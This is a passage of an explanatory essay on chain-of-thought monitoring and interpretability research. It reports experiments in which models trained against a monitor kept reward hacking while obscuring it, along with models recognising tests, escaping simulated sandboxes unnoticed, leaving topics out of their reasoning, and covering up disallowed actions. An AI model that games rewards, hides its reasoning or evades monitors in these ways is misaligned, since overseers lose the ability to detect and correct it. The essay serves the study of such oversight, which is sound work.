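In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model against a monitor, a second AI that reads the model's reasoning, can teach the model to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to detect in its reasoning.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, built a similar experiment. They gave a small language model programming problems with two visible tests. It could earn its reward by solving the problem or by cheating, which meant writing code that passed only those two tests. A hidden third test told the researchers which it had done. The monitor saw the problem and the model's reasoning, but not the code, and judged whether the model was cheating. The researchers first trained the model briefly on examples of cheating, so that it would try both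 approaches. These are the results at the end of training, averaged over three runs:

| What the training rewarded | Monitor accuracy | Cheating | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the visible tests | 92% | 96% | 3% |
| Visible tests and the monitor's approval | 28% | 72% | 25% |
| Visible tests, approval and informative reasoning | 89% | 12% | 71% |
| Passing all three tests | 92% | 7% | 78% |

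Rewarding the model for the monitor's approval had both effects that Yudkowsky described. The model cheated less, but the monitor became nearly useless. Its 28% accuracy is almost exactly what it would have scored by labeling every attempt as honest. Accuracy is an awkward measure here, since labeling every attempt as cheating would have scored 96% in the first row. But the change between the first two rows is too large to dismiss. The timing also fits, since cheating fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned as the monitor began to fail.

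The last row shows the four steps working as intended. The model cheated because two tests were too few. When the researchers rewarded it for passing all three, it mostly stopped cheating, and the monitor could still confirm this because they had not trained the model against the monitor. Rewarding a model for cheating while punishing it for reasoning about cheating is the kind of design that Arbital compares to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside. However, developers often have no complete test to add.

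Anwar and colleagues also tried mathematics problems with a flaw in the scoring, and the translation of mathematical statements into a formal language. Even when training put no pressure on the reasoning, the monitor's accuracy was only 32% and 16%, respectively. With the pressure, accuracy fell to 6% and 1%, and cheating in the translation task rose from 85% to 98%. This counts against Hubinger's reply, since an ordinary training procedure was enough to defeat the monitor. However, the monitor was also a small model, far from the good overseer he had in mind.

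The "informative reasoning" in the third row is a measure of how much the model's reasoning tells us about its output. For each problem *x*, the model makes 16 attempts. Attempt *i* has reasoning *zᵢ* and output *oᵢ*, and its score, before some rescaling, is

log *P*(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) − log [(1/16) Σₖ *P*(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*)]

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the output. If an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across all 16 pieces of reasoning, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. If the model would have produced that output whatever it had written, the score is zero. The calculation needs no labels showing which attempts were cheating.

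It uses the model's own reading of its reasoning, though, and reasoning in a private code could score well. So a high score doesn't guarantee conceptual legibility, and legibility would not be enough anyway. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. On a scale from 0 to 4, the programming model that had trained on the visible tests alone scored 4.0 for legibility but 0.8 for coverage.

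Shah returned to the question of training pressure with colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026). They argue that rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads is harmful only if text that earns the reward can't describe the thinking needed for a good output. A reward for writing in capital letters is harmless, because the model can still say in capitals that it is going to cheat. A penalty for mentioning cheating, however, conflicts with a reward the model can earn by cheating. They tested several pairs of rewards on two tasks, one about hidden flaws in code and the other about tracking coin flips. Monitoring collapsed when the rewards conflicted but kept working otherwise.

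This narrows Yudkowsky's objection, but the conflicting case is the one he was worried about. The theory also doesn't obviously explain why the mathematics monitor failed without any pressure on the reasoning. One possible explanation is that cheating took no reasoning, because the flawed scoring accepted any negative number as an answer. Kaufmann and colleagues are mainly concerned with tasks where the model has to do important work in its chain of thought.

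Some of the damage is reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a model that cheated on 86% of programming problems while a monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. They trained it further to make its reasoning informative, while limiting changes to the outputs that followed from a given piece of reasoning. Cheating fell to 27%, and the monitor caught more of it, though still only 37%, with false alarms on about 4% of the other attempts. The extra training never used a monitor's verdict, so it followed Cotra's caution against using the tools in training. Most of the improvement came from the model switching to reasoning that led to correct code, and less from it admitting to cheating. But the researchers had damaged these models on purpose, and they have yet to show that the method repairs failures that arise by themselves in stronger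 systems.

Developers have also put pressure on chains of thought by accident. OpenAI has a policy against grading them during reinforcement learning, but discovered that it had done so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake.

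## Whether powerful AI can be built so that people understand it

Between 2017 and 2020, MIRI tried to develop the kind of AI that the understandability principle recommends. MIRI (2018) wanted to replace gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks, with new foundations for optimisation, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". It wanted these to work on as wide a range of problems as gradient descent does. But MIRI did not try to match machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment, and it did not expect its algorithms to classify pictures of cats any time soon. Its researchers measured their progress mainly by whether they had become less confused about ideas such as "optimisation", and they had few working demonstrations.

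In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. If MIRI executed a sound idea badly, another team could pursue it. If the subject is very hard, another team would need more people or more time. If the theory was wrong, the failure is little evidence against approaches that start from a different theory.

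Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because MIRI kept most of the research secret, though Soares said the work was moving too slowly given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. All of MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, some of it on moving staff during the pandemic. The failure is therefore decent evidence that a small group could not replace gradient descent in three years, but weak evidence about what a large field could do in thirty years.

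In 2021 a critic told MIRI that it had bet heavily against deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and had lost. MIRI's side accepted this in two senses. Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to master the board game Go, and MIRI had gambled on finding a more alignable kind of AI, though it thought the gamble would probably fail. But MIRI had also predicted that deep networks would be too opaque to align, and it was as pessimistic about that as ever. The critic answered that an AI's character depends more on its training data than on its architecture, so developers could limit an AI by limiting what it learns about. An AI trained only on Atari games would be nothing to fear, but it would also have little use, and the systems that worry people are trained on most of the internet.

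### Building networks that people can read

A less drastic approach is to keep gradient descent and restrict the networks it can produce. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, each unit connects to many units in the next layer. Two layers of 1,000 units can have a million connections between them, and a single unit may take part in many unrelated jobs. The researchers forced most of the connection strengths, or weights, to be zero during training, leaving each unit with only a few connections.

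The researchers then gave the model simple tasks and, for each task, removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining parts are called a circuit. One task was to decide whether a piece of text in a computer program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, a person can follow the whole process: one unit detects the opening mark, another registers which type it is, and a later component copies the type to the end of the text.

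Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the network alone, the model did much worse at the task, so it had been using that circuit.

Making the weights sparser made models easier to read but less capable for their size. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas a modern language model has billions. The 16-fold figure doesn't reflect this loss of capability because it compares models of equal skill, and a sparse model has to be bigger to reach the same skill.

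*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, tested whether single weights could be explained on their own. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be, far more than in dense models. But the models were still small, and explaining individual weights is far from explaining a model's plans.

Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states. If this worked for large models, a company could sell the dense model and study the sparse one, which would avoid most of the loss in capability. But the company would have to trust that the sparse model works the same way as the dense one, including in the rare situations where the dense one misbehaves.

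### Reading networks after training

Most interpretability researchers study networks produced by ordinary training. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the field's ambitious hope as reading a network the way people read a computer program. One obstacle is that networks represent many concepts with a limited number of units. Researchers think this creates strong connections that serve no purpose, for example between two components that are never active at the same time. Someone reading the weights would mistake such a connection for part of the program.

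Individual neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined a model from the Qwen family. When they switched off the weakest 92% of its neurons' activations each time the model ran, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to judge whether a passage would make a given neuron fire. It was right 95% of the time, though the comparison was with random text, which is easy to distinguish from, for example, mentions of Colorado. Even a complete set of neuron descriptions would not explain how the neurons work together.

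Two of the largest interpretability teams have lowered their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team said it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure whether its work helped. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier hoped for something like a highly accurate MRI scan of an AI before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

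In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, gave an example of what changed his mind. Anthropic had tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour and found none, because the model detected that it was being tested. The researchers recorded its internal activity on one prompt about being tested and another about talking to a real user. They subtracted one recording from the other and removed this difference from the model's activity while it worked. The model stopped treating the tests as tests, and Anthropic could measure its behaviour again. Nobody had worked out how the network recognises a test, and Nanda said that the attempts at near-complete understanding had been no use here.

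His own team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into many separate features. They were useful for generating explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

Lindsey's reasons are more urgent. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. When this happens, investigators need to know what the model was thinking, and its written reasoning may not show this.

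One of Anthropic's newer tools turns a model's internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first describes a piece of the original model's activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. A better description allows a better reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped auditors find cases where the model's internal activity represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The auditors confirmed these cases by other means.

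This is active transparency, though it avoids the danger that worried Yudkowsky, because training rewards the descriptions for carrying information and not for satisfying a person. But the training doesn't require them to be true in the ordinary sense. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the new approach, objects that the first copy can invent thoughts the model never had, and that users can't trace a description back to the part of the activity that led to it.

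According to the same critique, researchers who must show results on a metric will end up with whatever improves it, whether or not it helps anyone understand the machine. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their discoveries would be good for. These are fair objections to abandoning the ambitious work altogether, but they are weaker against a team that expects to need its results within a year or two. Nanda's doubts are about feasibility as well as priorities. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reported that Nanda saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking, and that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

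The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, still has the ambitious goal of using a network's weights to calculate how often it would do something catastrophic, without waiting for a catastrophe to turn up in testing. One of its researchers set out the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. ARC's rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

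Here is a simplified example. Suppose a network causes a disaster only when two of its parts misfire together, and each part misfires on one input in 1,000. If the misfires are independent, the disaster rate is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If a disaster happens only when two parts of a network misfire together, and each part misfires on one in 1,000 inputs, a developer can multiply the two rates to estimate that the disaster occurs on one input in a million. Running 1,000 tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it even once. But if both parts misfire on exactly the same inputs, the true rate is one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than the estimate. Breaking a network into harmless-looking pieces is therefore not enough unless the pieces are also unable to "conspire", as the ARC researcher puts it. This is why a dictionary of neurons would not rule out deception.

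ARC can already estimate the average output of a simple kind of network more efficiently than by running it on samples, but this result holds only on average over networks with random weights. Training gives a network structure, which ARC would have to identify and use in the estimate. The researcher admits that, for this part of the plan, ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

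He also gives a reason to doubt that people can always understand a network by studying it after training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that studying its code for any feasible amount of time reveals nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

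If ARC succeeded, operators would get an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but perhaps no explanation that a person could follow. This route to safety would need less human understanding than the principle suggests. ARC also intends to train the network to lower the estimate, so the estimate would have to stay accurate under the kind of pressure that makes most monitors unreliable.

### Keeping the reasoning in words

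Developers could avoid much of this work if models had to do their important thinking in writing. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that they do on hard enough tasks. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so for a long problem it must write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person uses paper for long division. But a model that can do more computation before each word needs to write down fewer of these results.

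The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving AI are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. Earlier models could solve problems that take a strong competition student up to about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models are also better at leaving a particular topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often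 models leave topics out without being told.

Researchers also tested monitors that see only a model's actions. They asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These results are a problem for supervisability too, because a developer who stops reading a model's reasoning can't simply rely on watching its behaviour instead.

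The developers' own findings support this. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. These models seem to have become less readable as a side effect of becoming more capable.

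### How much understanding is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that companies grow today's AI rather than design it, and that nobody should push such systems to superintelligence. The companion page *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025) explains why they nonetheless think people could understand intelligence. The same human brains that made handaxes later invented nuclear reactors, without a special region for nuclear engineering, so some general pattern must be at work. Scientists have a good record of explaining patterns that once looked mysterious.

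They distinguish understanding intelligence in general from understanding any particular AI. A scientist can know what fire is without being able to predict which ember will float west. Likewise, people might develop a mature science of intelligence and still not understand ChatGPT, since the machinery behind one of its habits might be in a thousand places. They conclude that it would be extremely unwise to scale up something like ChatGPT, and that intelligence does not have to be messy to work.

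Their example of a superhuman AI that people fully understand is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Programmers wrote it by hand, so they can inspect any piece of its code and see what it is for. This proves that a machine can be both understandable and better than any human at something. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and even in chess the hand-written approach did not stay ahead. Stockfish, a leading chess program, added a neural network to evaluate positions in 2020 because it played better with one. The regularity of intelligence is a good reason to expect a science of it eventually, but it is weak evidence that an AI built on that science would keep up with one grown through training.

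In *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should study complex systems from the top down instead of trying to explain networks piece by piece. A weather forecaster, for example, works with pressure and temperature and ignores individual molecules. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment supports their view, since the researchers found and changed something like a belief without knowing the underlying mechanism.

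Unlike the weather, a model has been optimised by training to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. The ARC researcher makes a similar distinction when he accepts ordinary sampling for facts about the world, such as how often people ask for help with homework, but not for facts about the model. Top-down methods are safest for measuring things that have not been optimised in this way.

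Others would accept partial understanding combined with other safeguards. Nanda called interpretability "not a silver bullet" and expects it to help other kinds of safety work. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten gets past. An AI that recognises tests or hides its intentions could make the safeguards fail together, so an interpretability tool is most valuable when it catches what the others miss. The tool that exposed Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicions is a good example. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply, correctly so far, that such tools have only worked on AI systems too weak to do irreparable damage.

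### Whether an understandable AI has to compete

MIRI's plan allowed for the possibility that an understandable AI would be slower, more expensive and worse at most things. In 2018 MIRI aimed to align AI systems for limited tasks. According to the 2021 reply to MIRI's critic, the main task would be some minimal act that ensures nobody else can destroy the world with AGI, which might involve using the AI to develop one new physical technology. An AI for this job would not have to outsell its competitors or beat them at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry, and the minimality principle would favour keeping it as limited as possible.

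It does have to be ready in time. Suppose, very crudely, that ability is a single number. Both kinds of AI start at level *S*. The task requires level *T*, and opaque AI becomes catastrophic at level *D*. The understandable AI improves by *r* points a year and the opaque AI by *q*. The understandable AI arrives in time if

(*T* − *S*)/*r* < (*D* − *S*)/*q*

Suppose both AIs start at *S* = 20, and the opaque AI gains *q* = 10 points a year and becomes catastrophic at *D* = 80. That takes six years, so the understandable AI needs to gain more than 5 points a year to pass *T* = 50 first. It can do this while remaining inferior to the opaque AI and improving only slightly more than half as fast.

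But if the task is as demanding as causing a catastrophe, then *T* is also 80, and the understandable AI has to improve faster than the opaque one. The argument is weakest here, because preventing every other developer in the world from building a dangerous AI is limited only in the sense that it is a single task. An AI that could do it might well be powerful enough to cause the catastrophe itself. MIRI's best answer is that ability varies by field, so a single number can't capture it. An AI could be brilliant at engineering while knowing little about people, and so be less dangerous than an equally skilled general AI. Nobody has built an AI like this that is also readable, and readable networks start out much less capable than opaque ones, so giving both sides the same *S* favors the understandable AI.

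The argument is much stronger for tasks that do not require outperforming a competitor. A hospital that needs an AI to calculate doses can use a readable one that is bad at everything else, provided it calculates doses well enough. This makes the hospital safer, but it does not reduce the risk from an opaque AI that someone else is building.

Changing *q* would help more. If an agreement between governments halved the speed of opaque AI to 5 points a year, the understandable AI would have twelve years instead of six. It would need just over 2.5 points a year for the easier task and just over 5 for the harder one. By 2023 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of its own research, and was calling for an international halt to progress toward AI smarter than humans. The legal scholar Christoph Winter takes a less drastic position in *Suspicious Minds* (2026), holding that advances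 in AI's capabilities cannot come at the expense of our ability to scrutinise it. A rule to that effect would remove the advantage of building an opaque AI, but only for the developers it binds.
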